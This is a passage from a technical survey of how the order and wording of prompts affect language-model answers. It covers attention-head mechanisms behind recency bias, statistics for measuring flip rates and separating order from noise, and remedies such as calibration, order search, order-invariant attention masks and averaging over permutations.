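To find out what the heads do, Gao and Gao knocked them out by replacing each head's output with its average over the whole set of prompts. This removes the information about the current prompt but still gives later layers a typical input. They chose the heads using one set of prompts, tested them on new ones, and knocked out the same number of random heads from the same layers for comparison. The table shows the change in margin, in nats, for prompts with twelve examples:

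| Heads knocked out | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | −0.74 | −0.56 |
| 20 random heads | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +1.90 |
| 24 random heads | +0.22 | +0.12 |

Knocking out the brakes roughly tripled Qwen's margin, but the model then favoured whichever label came last. The brakes suppress a recent label whether or not it is correct, so they reduce recency bias but also weaken correct answers.

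No single head causes the recency bias in these two models, so deleting one would not remove it. In Llama, knocking out any one of the 288 heads tested changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats, while knocking out the 24 brakes together changed it by 1.90. In a third model, SmolLM3-3B, however, three heads accounted for most of the effect of order.

In one case in the same study, the amount of attention a token received was a poor guide to its usefulness. Qwen's most selective readers put 34–36% of their attention on the first word of the prompt, however many labels matched the new sentence. In prompts with repeated labels, erasing the information that the upper layers took from that word had no measurable effect on the margin. Replacing it with the corresponding information from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.5 nats, so the word was not entirely irrelevant.

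### Neutral on average, sensitive in single prompts

With twelve examples, the brake heads almost exactly offset the reader heads' bias towards late labels on average, but not on each prompt. Shuffling the examples left the average margin unchanged but moved the margin by more than one nat on half of the prompts.

A shift of one nat is large for this task. The average margin with twelve examples was 0.68 nats, which gives the correct label a probability of 66% if the two labels are the only possible answers. Lowering the margin by one nat reduces this probability to 42%, which changes the model's answer.

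The same shift would matter less for an answer with a larger margin. In a separate set of prompts, the labels were meaningful words such as "animal" and "food", and Qwen's average margin was 5.4 nats. Losing one nat would rarely change the answer. When Gao and Gao swapped the words, labelling sentences about animals "food", the average margin fell to 0.35 nats, and a small shift could again change the answer. They did not report how much order moved the margin in these prompts. If the shifts are of similar size, this would fit the earlier conjecture about multiple-choice questions, that position matters mainly when a model is unsure.

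An earlier study, *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024), helps to explain why the readers favour late labels. It examined Llama-7B and GPT-J on similar prompts with four examples, and identified six important heads for the label "foo" and six for "bar" in each model. Disabling the six heads for the correct label reduced average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. These heads resemble the readers because they compare the new sentence with the examples and copy the label of the closest match.

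Yu and Ananiadou suggested that positional encoding raises the attention scores of nearby labels. When they removed its effect from the twelve heads, recency bias fell by 17%, which supports the explanation but leaves most of the bias unexplained. Some of the rest may arise in earlier layers, which changing the twelve heads would not affect. They think that in those layers the vector at the last position takes in more from nearby examples than from distant ones.

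Gao and Gao found the same recency bias in the readers' attention, along with factors that offset it. Their results might explain why some newer models lack the strong recency bias of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, but neither study tested GPT-3, and the few-shot prompts used with it were different.

The main evidence for the balance between readers and brakes comes from base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They were tested on two-class tasks with short sentences and at most twelve examples. Both groups of heads also appeared in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the heads that Gao and Gao identified in the 4-billion-parameter base model still accounted for most of the effect in its instruction-trained version. Gao and Gao did not study long documents, conversations or multiple-choice options, where other mechanisms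 may matter more.

How training produces the brakes is also unknown. Gao and Gao expected them to grow stronger if a model was trained on prompts with many examples, where recency bias is harmful. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on such prompts for 400 steps and gave another copy the same amount of training on prompts with few examples. Knocking out the brakes afterwards raised the margin by 1.32 nats in the first copy and 1.44 in the second, about the same as before the training. The readers did change, and knocking them out did about three times as much damage in both copies as it had before.

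## How to measure order sensitivity

Measuring order sensitivity requires recording individual answers as well as the average, because an average can hide the effect of order, as it did with Gao and Gao's shuffled prompts. It also requires separating the effect of order from random variation in answers to identical prompts.

### A procedure

An experimenter can do this in four steps:

1. Choose material whose order should not matter, and check the exact wording for exceptions such as "all of the above".
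2. Write out several permutations of each prompt and keep everything else the same.
3. Send each version to the model several times with the same settings.
4. Compare the answers from different orders with the answers from repeats of one order.

The difficulty of the questions matters too. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test by Tamba, who ran four commercial models on every order of the options. Position bias was statistically detectable only when a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few mistakes for a bias to show.

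Four options have 24 permutations, so testing them all with repeats takes many runs. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) uses only the four rotations: ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA. Each option appears once in every position, so no option benefits overall from a model's preference for one position. Rotations can miss some effects because most options keep the same neighbours.

Experimenters should test every order on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much this helps when comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At about 50% accuracy, the models must differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable if the experimenter treats their scores as independent samples. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to about 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between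 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies to one model tested with two orders.

It also helps to mix the calls for different orders. If all the calls for one order run in the morning and all the calls for another in the evening, a change in server load could look like an effect of order.

### Gap, standard deviation and flip rate

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Best-to-worst gap | Highest accuracy in any tested order minus the lowest | How much could a lucky or unlucky order change the score? |
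| Standard deviation | Typical distance of each order's accuracy from the average | How far off is a score from one arbitrary order likely to be? |
| Flip rate | Share of questions whose answer changes between orders | How many individual answers depend on the order? |

The gap in accuracy between the best and worst orders grows with the number of orders tested. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the gap averages about 2.3 standard deviations with five orders and about 3.9 with 24. Gaps from studies that tested different numbers of orders are therefore not comparable.

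Significance tests can also mislead when they compare only the best and worst runs. In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 eight times on each of three benchmarks, with different few-shot examples each time. The best and worst runs differed by 7 to 12 points, and the difference was significant in all six combinations of model and benchmark. But an ordinary significance test assumes that the experimenter chose the two runs before seeing the scores. Eight runs contain 28 pairs, so the most extreme pair will often pass the test by chance. Four of the six p-values were between 0.01 and 0.05, which is weak evidence when the pair was chosen for having the largest gap.

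To measure the flip rate, the experimenter has to track the content of the chosen option instead of its letter. A model that answers "A" under all four rotations has chosen four different options. Adding orders can raise the flip rate but never lower it, so flip rates too should be compared only when they were measured with the same number of orders.

A low flip rate is not always a good sign, because an answer can be stable and wrong, as with the model judges described earlier. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes another case, from a social bias test in which models could decline to choose between two groups of people. Swapping the groups changed only 1% of one model's answers, because it nearly always declined.

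### What accuracy hides

Suppose a model answers 500 true-or-false questions, and its answers to 400 of them are the same in every order. On each of the other 100, half of all orders lead to the right answer and half to the wrong one, independently of the other questions. The number of these 100 that the model gets right has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so its accuracy over all 500 has a standard deviation of 5/500, or one percentage point. The gap between the best and worst of ten orders would be about three points. But the flip rate over ten orders would be 20%, because each of the 100 questions will almost certainly get both answers. Over two orders, it would be about 10%.

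Now suppose that each order is either good for all 100 questions or bad for all of them. The flip rate over ten orders is still almost certain to be 20%, but accuracy differs by 20 points between good and bad orders, and its standard deviation is ten points. The standard deviation thus depends heavily on whether an order helps or hurts different questions together.

Li, Wu and colleagues use this fact to get steadier benchmark scores by drawing new settings, such as the few-shot examples and the prompt format, for every question instead of once per run. In the second case above, a separate random order for each question would bring the standard deviation back down to one point. They report that their method reaches the same stability as averaging over ordinary runs with less than half the computation. It suits comparisons between models but not studies of order sensitivity, because it would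 hide the effect being measured.

A model's accuracy can stay steady across prompts even when its individual answers change. *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2025) reports that more than half of the answers were inconsistent across prompts on several tests of hallucination (the invention of false facts), although earlier work had found stable accuracy.

Ok and colleagues point out that the accuracies in any two of the tested orders differ by at most the flip rate, because only a question that flips can be right in one order and wrong in another. They also found that more accurate models flip less. Across 41 versions of open models and 12 benchmarks, the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95.

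Counting how often a model picks each letter can hide flips in the same way. For example, two models might answer four-option questions under all four rotations. One flips on 40% of the questions, and on those it picks A 43.75% of the time and the other three letters equally often. The other flips on 10% of the questions and always picks A on them. Both models pick A in 32.5% of all answers and have identical letter counts, but reordering affects four times as many questions in the first model. Ok and colleagues prove that the standard deviation of the letter shares equals the flip rate multiplied by the standard deviation of the letter shares on the flipping questions alone. They recommend reporting both factors alongside accuracy.

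An order-insensitive model may not be ideal for imitating survey respondents, because people's answers depend on order too. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that reversing the options on an American survey question about attention to politics lowered the share of people choosing one category by 4.4 points. The same change lowered it by 10.6 points for a Mistral model and by 0.3 points for an OpenAI model. Neither model matched the human shift. These are net shifts, so they leave out any changes that cancelled each other.

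### Separating order from noise

Repeats make it possible to separate the effect of order from ordinary noise. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the variance of the score on a single question splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between orders + average variance within an order

Let p be the chance of a right answer in a given order. The first part is the variance of p across the orders, and the second is the average of p(1 − p). Here are three imaginary questions, each in four orders:

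| Chance of a right answer in each order | Between orders | Within an order | Share due to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0% |
| 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.25 | 0 | 100% |
| 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% |

An experimenter who sent each version once could get two right and two wrong answers on any of the three questions. They would have to repeat each version to find that order doesn't affect the answers to the first question and that it alone determines the answers to the second.

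With few repeats, some of the apparent variance between orders is noise. Suppose ten calls for each of four orders on the third question gave 8, 6, 4 and 2 right answers. The usual sample formulas, which divide by one less than the number of observations, give a variance of 0.067 between the four averages and 0.222 within an order. Because each average comes from ten calls, noise adds 0.222 ÷ 10 = 0.022 to the variance between averages. Subtracting this leaves a variance of about 0.044 due to order, which is 17% of the corrected total instead of 20%.

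A design that takes less compute sends each question twice in each of two orders. If the question has only two possible answers and the model is right with probability p in one order and q in the other, the rate of disagreement between orders exceeds the average rate between repeats in the same order by (p − q)². With probabilities of 90% and 50%, for example, answers disagree 50% of the time between orders and 34% of the time within them, a difference of 0.16, or 0.4².

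*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) used this design to test how 25 model judges respond to reworded instructions. Rewording lowered agreement by more than the judges' own noise on all four tasks. Agreement fell most when the judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5.

Subtracting the noise can make a very inconsistent model look insensitive. If noise pulls probabilities of 95% and 5% towards the middle, to 60% and 40%, the excess disagreement falls from 81 points to 4. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret a result when the judge gives the same answer on fewer than 90% of the repeats. In their study, one judge seemed less sensitive to wording when it ran inside agent software, because its repeats had become so inconsistent.

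### Measurements of other prompt changes

The same methods work for changes in wording. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School study, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 198 difficult science questions, with each question asked 100 times per wording at temperature zero. Replacing "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 61 percentage points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Over the whole set, the share of questions it answered correctly in a majority of attempts differed by four points between the two wordings, which was not statistically significant.

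Random variation between independent calls cannot explain the largest shifts. With 100 calls per wording, the difference on a single question has a standard error of at most seven points, so the largest of 198 random differences would be about 20 points. But the calls may not have been independent. If the two wordings were tested at different times, a change in the service could have contributed to the shifts.

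The repeats also show how much a score depends on the definition of success. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o scored about 18 points higher when 51 correct attempts out of 100 were enough to pass a question than when all 100 had to be correct.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, apply a similarly strict standard to 544 easy questions in groups of four closely related ones. The five best of 18 models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related questions. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers that each have a 97% chance of being correct are all correct only 89% of the time. The combined score also includes ordinary noise and differences between the questions, so it is a good measure of whether users can rely on a model, but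 not of how sensitive the model is to wording or order.

In a five-day project in 2026, a group of trainees tested 14 models on honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They compared how much scores changed when a prompt was reworded with how much they changed when the same prompt was repeated. For nearly all the models, rewording changed sycophancy scores more than repetition did. The difference was less clear on the other two tests, and more capable models were not consistently more stable. The trainees used only two or three basic prompts per test, so the results may not generalise. Presenting a situation as hypothetical had the most consistent effect, but this arguably changes the question.

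Estimates of how much variance comes from the prompt differ widely. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered benchmark questions with typos, extra characters, added text and paraphrases. Differences between versions of the same question accounted for about half of the variance in most open models, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU to the prompt, with accuracy staying between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings.

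These percentages describe different quantities. The *Brittlebench* figure is for single answers, where every change counts. Messing's figure is for the average score over 200 questions, where changes in opposite directions cancel. In the first 500-question example, if the model is right on 300 of the 400 fixed questions, order accounts for 24% of the variance of single answers but moves the average score by only about one point.

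The *Brittlebench* figure may also be too high. Romanou and colleagues describe it as an upper limit because they ran each version only once and could not subtract ordinary noise. The drop in score also depends on the kind of change. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 6.5 points under the most harmful change to individual words, such as typos, but only 0.4 under the most harmful paraphrase.

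### Is the sensitivity in the model or in the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. Some scoring software looks for an answer in a fixed format and marks anything else wrong. Another common method compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options, instead of checking a written answer. With either method, changing the prompt can lower a model's score even when the model would still have written the right answer.

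To test this, they wrote 12 versions of the prompt for each of six benchmarks and ran seven models with greedy decoding. They scored the replies first with the usual software and then with a language model judge, which saw the question, the correct answer and the reply. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts when scored by the software, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of four open models under different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92.

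The paper also gives a range of 17 points for Gemma-2 with the model judge, but this must be a mistake. Twelve scores with a range of 17 points have a standard deviation of at least 3.5, so the correct range is probably 1.7.

Other results support the argument. On a set of mathematics problems, where the usual software already recognised equivalent expressions, rankings were about equally stable with both kinds of scoring. Messing's MMLU experiment originally had a fifth wording that did not tell the models to answer with a letter, and many replies ran out of space before reaching an answer. Messing excluded that wording, but including it and scoring the unfinished replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to the prompt from 2.7% to 70%.

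However, Hua and colleagues' human graders also found changes that scoring software cannot explain. For each benchmark, they marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 prompts. Only 73% of the questions were marked consistently right or consistently wrong across the prompts, and on GPQA, the difficult science test that the Wharton study also used, the figure was 52%. Hua and colleagues present this as evidence of stability, but correctness still changed with the prompt on the other 27% of questions. Some of these changes may be noise, since the experiment had no repeats. Still, the results fit the earlier 500-question example, in which a steady average hides many individual changes.

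Bellibatlu and colleagues also object that a model judge is itself sensitive to the wording of its instructions. The objection is fair in general but weaker for the *Flaw or Artifact?* experiment, because the judge was given the correct answer, which makes its task much easier than deciding which of two replies is better. Its marks also agreed closely with those of the human graders, and a second judge gave nearly the same accuracies on the school science questions.

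The scoring objection applies less directly to order sensitivity. Hua and colleagues changed the wording and format of prompts, whereas reordering options or examples leaves the requested format the same. If a model clearly names a different option when the order changes, rigid matching cannot explain the difference.

Scoring can still distort a measurement of order sensitivity if some replies are unreadable, as may have happened in Verma's test of five example orders. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* contains another possible case. Swapping two options changed 40–67% of the answers from a model with 9 billion parameters, depending on the category of question, but only 18–27% after the experimenters switched off its reasoning. The run without reasoning allowed 32 tokens per reply. If the run with reasoning had the same limit, many replies would have ended before the model reached an answer.

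An experimenter can check whether unreadable replies are raising the flip rate by keeping the full replies and counting the unreadable ones separately for each order. If the flip rate falls sharply when the count includes only questions with readable answers in every order, much of the apparent order sensitivity came from the scoring.

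## Correcting for order and averaging over it

Developers have four ways to reduce the effect of order, and each rests on a different assumption. They can correct the model's output, which works if the order pushes all answers in the same direction. They can search for an order that does well on trial questions, which works if it also does well on new ones. They can redesign the computation so that order has no effect, which works if the model doesn't need to compare the items as it reads them. Or they can ask the question in several orders and average the answers, which works if the errors from different orders cancel.

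### Correcting the output

Zhao and colleagues corrected GPT-3's answers with a method they call contextual calibration. They kept the two labelled example reviews, "Subpar acting." and "Beautiful film.", and replaced the review to be classified with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%.

The correction divides each label's probability by the probability it had for the empty input, and the results can then be rescaled to add up to one. Suppose a real review scores 0.60 for Positive and 0.40 for Negative:

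- Positive: 0.60 ÷ 0.618 = 0.971
- Negative: 0.40 ÷ 0.382 = 1.047
- corrected probability of Positive: 0.971 ÷ (0.971 + 1.047) = 0.48

The answer changes from Positive to Negative. With two labels, the method moves the threshold for answering Positive from 50% to 61.8%. It needs no labelled data. The experimenter makes a new estimate for each order of the examples, so the method can correct a bias towards Negative in one order and towards Positive in another.

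With four examples, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's average accuracy on AG News from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation across five sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. When the 2.7-billion-parameter model sorted questions by type, calibration raised its accuracy from 25.8% to 38.6% but also increased the standard deviation from 11.5 to 13.2 points. Accuracy also depends on the choice of empty input. In one test on SST-2, it was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs in their main experiments.

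Lu and colleagues applied calibration to every order of a set of examples with the largest GPT-2 model. Accuracy was much higher but still varied widely between orders. For a given prompt, calibration applies the same factors to every question, so it can remove a general lean towards one label but not an effect that favours Positive for some reviews and Negative for others, like the one in Gao and Gao's shuffled prompts.

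### Searching for a good order

Lu and colleagues found that most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every sentence the same label, so they looked for orders that produced a more even mix of labels. To do this without labelled data, they prompted the model with each of the 24 orders of four examples and had it generate a new example. They discarded the generated labels, pooled the sentences, and tested every order on the pooled sentences.

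Their first score, GlobalE, is the entropy of the predicted labels over the whole pool. In a two-label task, an order that leads the model to answer Positive 90% of the time scores 0.47 bits, and one that produces an even split scores 1 bit. The second score, LocalE, is the entropy of the label probabilities for each sentence, averaged over all the sentences, which penalises overconfidence. They kept the four orders with the highest score.

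GlobalE improved accuracy over an average order by a relative 13% on average, and LocalE by 9.6%. A 13% relative gain would take a model from 60% to about 68%. On SST-2, GlobalE raised the largest GPT-2 model from 66.8% to 81.8%, compared with 86.1% for the four orders that actually performed best. The largest GPT-3 stayed at 93.9%, as it had little to gain. The method assumes that the correct labels are fairly evenly balanced. If nine in ten of the pooled sentences really were positive, an order that produced an even split would cause many mistakes.

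Newer models seem to benefit less. In *PLR*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) tested both scores on five classification tasks with four examples. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 71.2% with the examples in their original order, did no better with GlobalE, and reached 72.2% with LocalE. However, the paper says both scores favour confident, low-entropy predictions, whereas Lu and colleagues chose the orders with high entropy. If the experiment followed that description, it tested nearly the opposite method.

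A developer with labelled data can measure each order's accuracy directly. In *Order Matters*, Li and colleagues tried up to 128 random orders on 1,000 labelled questions, then used the best one on a separate test. In classification, trying 16 to 32 orders recovered over 98% of the best order's accuracy, and about 250 labelled questions worked nearly as well as 1,000.

The 98% overstates the benefit of searching, because a random order already had 91% of the best order's accuracy. Across the twelve models and three classification datasets with full results for 128 orders, accuracy averaged 54.2% for a random order, 58.8% for the selected one and 59.8% for the best, so the search added 4.6 points. The developer also has to repeat the search for each task, since transfer between GSM8K and MATH failed. It may be simpler to put many of the 250 labelled questions into the prompt as examples, given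 the earlier finding that newer models are less sensitive to the order of long lists.

Random search covers a smaller share of the possible orders as the list grows, and 32 examples can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways. Batorski and Swoboda instead learn which examples should come early, using a Plackett–Luce distribution. The distribution gives each example a weight and fills each place in turn by drawing from the remaining examples with probability proportional to their weights. If examples A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, the order A, B, C has a probability of 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%. The reverse order has a probability of 1/7 × 2/6, or 5%.

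The program starts with equal weights, draws a batch of orders and tests them on labelled questions. It then adjusts the weights to make the best fifth of those orders more likely, and repeats. One set of weights can't express a rule such as "put B second only if A is first", so one version combines four sets.

With four examples, that version beat a random search over the same number of orders by 0.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. The advantage grew to 1.8 and 1.7 points with 16 examples. A small advantage is to be expected with four examples, because a random search can easily cover most of the 24 possible orders.

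### Making the computation ignore order

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, removed the effect of order from already trained models. Their method, set-based prompting, changes how the model processes a set of items, such as the options of a question. The attention mask stops the tokens of one option from attending to any other option, and every option starts at the same position number. If the question ends at position 10, every option starts at position 11.

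Each option's vectors then depend only on the question and the option's own words, not on the order of the options. The text after the options can still draw on all of them, but attention takes a weighted average, which is the same in any order. McIlroy-Young and colleagues proved that reordering the options cannot change the output. The words within each option keep their order. The letters A to D must be removed because they would reveal which option came first.

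The method guarantees consistent answers, but not accurate ones. On MMLU, its accuracy with the Llama 2 models was at least as good as that of the middle half of the 24 ordinary orders of the options, but with Llama 3 it was as bad as the worst order. One likely reason is that the models had not been trained on prompts in which several tokens share a position number. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained a model on such prompts and reported higher accuracy on MMLU and on two sets of questions unlike the training data.

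The mask also means that the model can compare the options only after reading them, which could hurt when the best choice depends on a detailed comparison. Amit (2026), in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*, trained three small models with the mask and restarted positions, and three without. The flip rates fell from 8.3% to 0.1%, from 18.2% to 1.2% and from 7.2% to 0.7%. Accuracy on the main test rose by 0.3 to 3.1 points, although the ordinary models did better on some kinds of question. The few remaining flips may come from rounding, since exact arithmetic should leave none.

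Amit also tested the two changes separately on the first model. The mask alone reduced the flip rate from 8.3% to 3.8%, but restarting the positions alone raised it to 12.2%. Without the mask, the model can still use earlier options when it processes later ones, and the position numbers no longer help it tell the options apart.

*Set-LLM* (2025) describes a more thorough redesign that removes the causal mask and the ordinary position signal. Without them, the model treats its prompt as an unordered bag of words. A new mask and position signal then restore word order where it matters, but not the order of items in a set.

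In *Batch-ICL*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024) put each few-shot example in a separate prompt. With four examples, they run the model four times, each time with one example followed by the question. They average the four attention outputs at the last position in a chosen layer. They then run the model on the question without examples, inserting this average at the same layer to produce the answer. The order of the examples doesn't affect the average.

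On RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters rose from 53.0% with an ordinary four-example prompt to 65.2% with the method. On AG News it rose only from 28.7% to 29.3%, but the ordinary prompt there was barely better than guessing among four topics. The method can also need less computation, because the computation for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. If each sentence and each label has length T, an ordinary prompt with four examples has length 9T and needs computation proportional to 81T². Four prompts of length 3T and one of length T need 37T² in total. Running AG News took 513 seconds instead of 697. Zhang and colleagues chose the layer using labelled validation data, so the method still needs some tuning.

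All these methods need access to the model's internals, and Guan and colleagues point out that users of closed commercial models don't have it.

### Averaging over orders

Averaging needs neither labelled data nor access to the model's internals. For m orders, written π₁ to πₘ, the averaged probability of an answer a is:

p̄(a) = [p(a | π₁) + p(a | π₂) + … + p(a | πₘ)] ÷ m

If a service returns only text, the share of calls that give an answer can be used in place of that answer's probability. Averaging suits questions with a fixed set of answers, since a program can't average free-form text such as essays.

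Averaging over every order gives the same result whatever order the user started with, because changing the starting order only rearranges the terms of the sum. But n items have n! orders, which is about 3.6 million for ten items and 2.4 quintillion for twenty.

A random sample of orders is usually enough, because the error depends on how many orders are drawn, not how many exist. If an answer's probability has a standard deviation of s across orders, the average over m random orders has a standard error of s ÷ √m. With s = 0.2, 16 orders give a standard error of 0.05, whether the list has five items or fifty. That is small enough to choose between two answers with average probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. If the averages are nearly equal, another sample could reverse their ranking, and halving the error takes four times as many calls.

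When a language model judges two answers, we can run it with the answers in both orders and average the probabilities. Suppose it would choose answer X with probability 0.6 if position had no effect, and that coming first adds 0.2 to either answer's probability. It then chooses X with probability 0.8 when X comes first and 0.4 when X comes second. The average is 0.6 because each answer has had the advantage once, whereas a single greedy call would pick whichever answer came first.

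Guan and colleagues told GPT-4o mini that a son can build a Lego castle by following the instructions and a daughter can design a Lego garden to go with it, then asked which child was smarter. The model chose whichever child was listed first. Averaging the answers from the two orders gives a tie, which is reasonable because the prompt contains no good basis for choosing.

Averaging over both orders does not cancel the effect of position if coming first helps one answer more than the other. Suppose a judge would prefer X to Y with probability 0.60 if position had no effect. Coming first adds 0.05 to X's probability but 0.30 to Y's, perhaps because Y has a more persuasive opening. The judge then prefers X with probability 0.65 when X comes first and 0.30 when Y does. The average is 0.475, so Y wins. More calls would not help, because the average already includes both orders.

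Averaging also can't correct an error that occurs in every order. A judge that always picks the longer answer will pick it in both positions. The four judges described earlier gave the same wrong verdict in both orders on some pairs, and averaging would not correct those verdicts.

If a program sorts the options alphabetically before every call, the model gets the same prompt whatever order the user chose. But a model that favours the first option will then consistently favour options near the start of the alphabet. Random orders spread that advantage fairly, but a new draw can change the answer. A developer can combine the two methods by sorting the options and then applying the same varied set of orders every time.

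### The remedies compared on one model

*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* tests several remedies on the same 1.7-billion-parameter model, which picks an option directly instead of writing an answer. The table gives averages over seven datasets. The worst-case loss is the average accuracy minus the share of questions the model answered correctly in every tested order.

| Remedy | Average accuracy | Worst-case loss (points) |
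|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 10.4 |
| Correction for a general preference for certain positions | 67.9% | 12.5 |
| Training with reshuffled options, two passes | 68.6% | 9.8 |
| Average of 2 random orders | 68.3% | 7.0 |
| Average of 4 random orders | 68.5% | 5.0 |
| Average of 8 random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 |
| Options processed separately from the question | 60.5% | 0 |
| Options masked from each other, no retraining | 66.8% | 0 |
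| Options masked from each other, trained that way | 67.9% | 0 |

The correction in this test estimates the model's preference for each position from a few questions asked in several orders. It did not help, which suggests that the effect of order differed from question to question. But the experimenters had trained the model on data with right answers spread evenly across positions, so it may have had little general preference to remove. A correction might work better for a judge like Gemma 2, whose many reversals are consistent with a strong preference for one position.

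Training with reshuffled options helped only slightly. After four passes through the data, accuracy on the three datasets unlike the training data fell from 59.5% to 57.1%, probably because the model overfitted to the repeated questions. *PEARL* (2025) describes a more targeted version, in which a second network searches for the orders that the model handles worst. Neither method guarantees that the model's answer will stay the same when the order changes.

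Averaging reduced the worst-case loss roughly in line with the square-root rule. Dividing 10.4 by the square roots of 2, 4 and 8 gives 7.4, 5.2 and 3.7 points, close to the measured losses. Average accuracy rose by less than a point, so the main benefit was consistency. On questions with ten options, averaging over all ten rotations left a larger loss (8.7 points) than averaging over eight random orders (7.8 points), another sign that rotations can miss some effects of order.

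Masking the options from each other gave the best result, with no worst-case loss and no drop in average accuracy when the model was trained with this masking. It took about as long per question as the unmodified model on short prompts, while averaging over eight orders cut the number of questions answered per second by about four-fifths. The masking still let the model use the question when processing the options, which was essential. When the model processed the options separately from the question, accuracy on questions such as "which of these is not …" was 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the unmodified model.

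## Randomised prompts as a test of uncertainty

Averaging over several prompts discards the spread of their answers, but that spread could help a user decide which answers to trust. The argument for using it has two premises:

1. The variants of the prompt all ask the same question.
2. A model that knew the answer would give it every time.

If both are true, a model whose answers disagree does not know the answer. But a model can make the same mistake every time, so agreement doesn't show that its answer is probably right, although users of the method often assume it does.

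Repeating one prompt can also produce disagreement, but Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *SPUQ* for varying the prompt as well, because a confidently wrong model tends to repeat its answer when the prompt stays the same. They asked GPT-3, "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" It answered no with a probability of 92%, although Jay-Z is about 17 years older. Given four paraphrases, it answered yes to two and no to two, each time with a probability of at least 83%. Half of the paraphrases supported the original answer, so their method gives it a confidence of 0.5.

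### Whether the variants ask the same question

Two of those paraphrases began "Is it likely that" and "Is it possible that". The right answer to both is still yes, but the change in wording could matter in a forecast, because many things are possible without being likely. Gao and colleagues give less weight to paraphrases that differ more from the original. This weighting offers little protection against a single word such as "possible", which changes the meaning but leaves most of the text the same.

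A model's answers can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the example "Who is the president of this country?" Their method has a language model write several clarifications, such as a note that the country is the United States, and asks the question with each one. A well-informed model will give a different answer for each country, so more knowledge would not remove the disagreement.

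Gao and colleagues therefore take disagreement between answers as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, while Hou and colleagues take it as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, which in their work comes from ambiguity in the input. Both interpretations can be right, because the first method tries to preserve the meaning of the question and the second deliberately narrows it. But a paraphrase can accidentally narrow an ambiguous question, and the resulting disagreement can be mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

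Hou and colleagues tested their interpretation with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions, some of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. They measured AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 50%. Disagreement between answers to clarified versions of a question scored 71.7%, and the entropy of repeated answers to the original question scored 54.9%. Disagreement scored 89.8% when the clarifications came from the dataset's own annotations, so poor clarifications caused much of the remaining error.

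Reordering the items in a prompt is less likely than paraphrasing to change the question. If the order of the items does not matter, every permutation is the same question in the same words.

### Whether knowledge guarantees a stable answer

A position bias can change a model's answer even when the model has some knowledge of the subject. Suppose a model must choose between "yes" and "no", and its knowledge alone would favour "yes" by a margin of k nats. The margin is the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Listing "yes" first adds b nats to the margin, and listing it second subtracts b.

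| Knowledge (k) | Position bias (b) | Chance of "yes" when listed first | When listed second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.2 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 96% | 23% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 99% | 69% |

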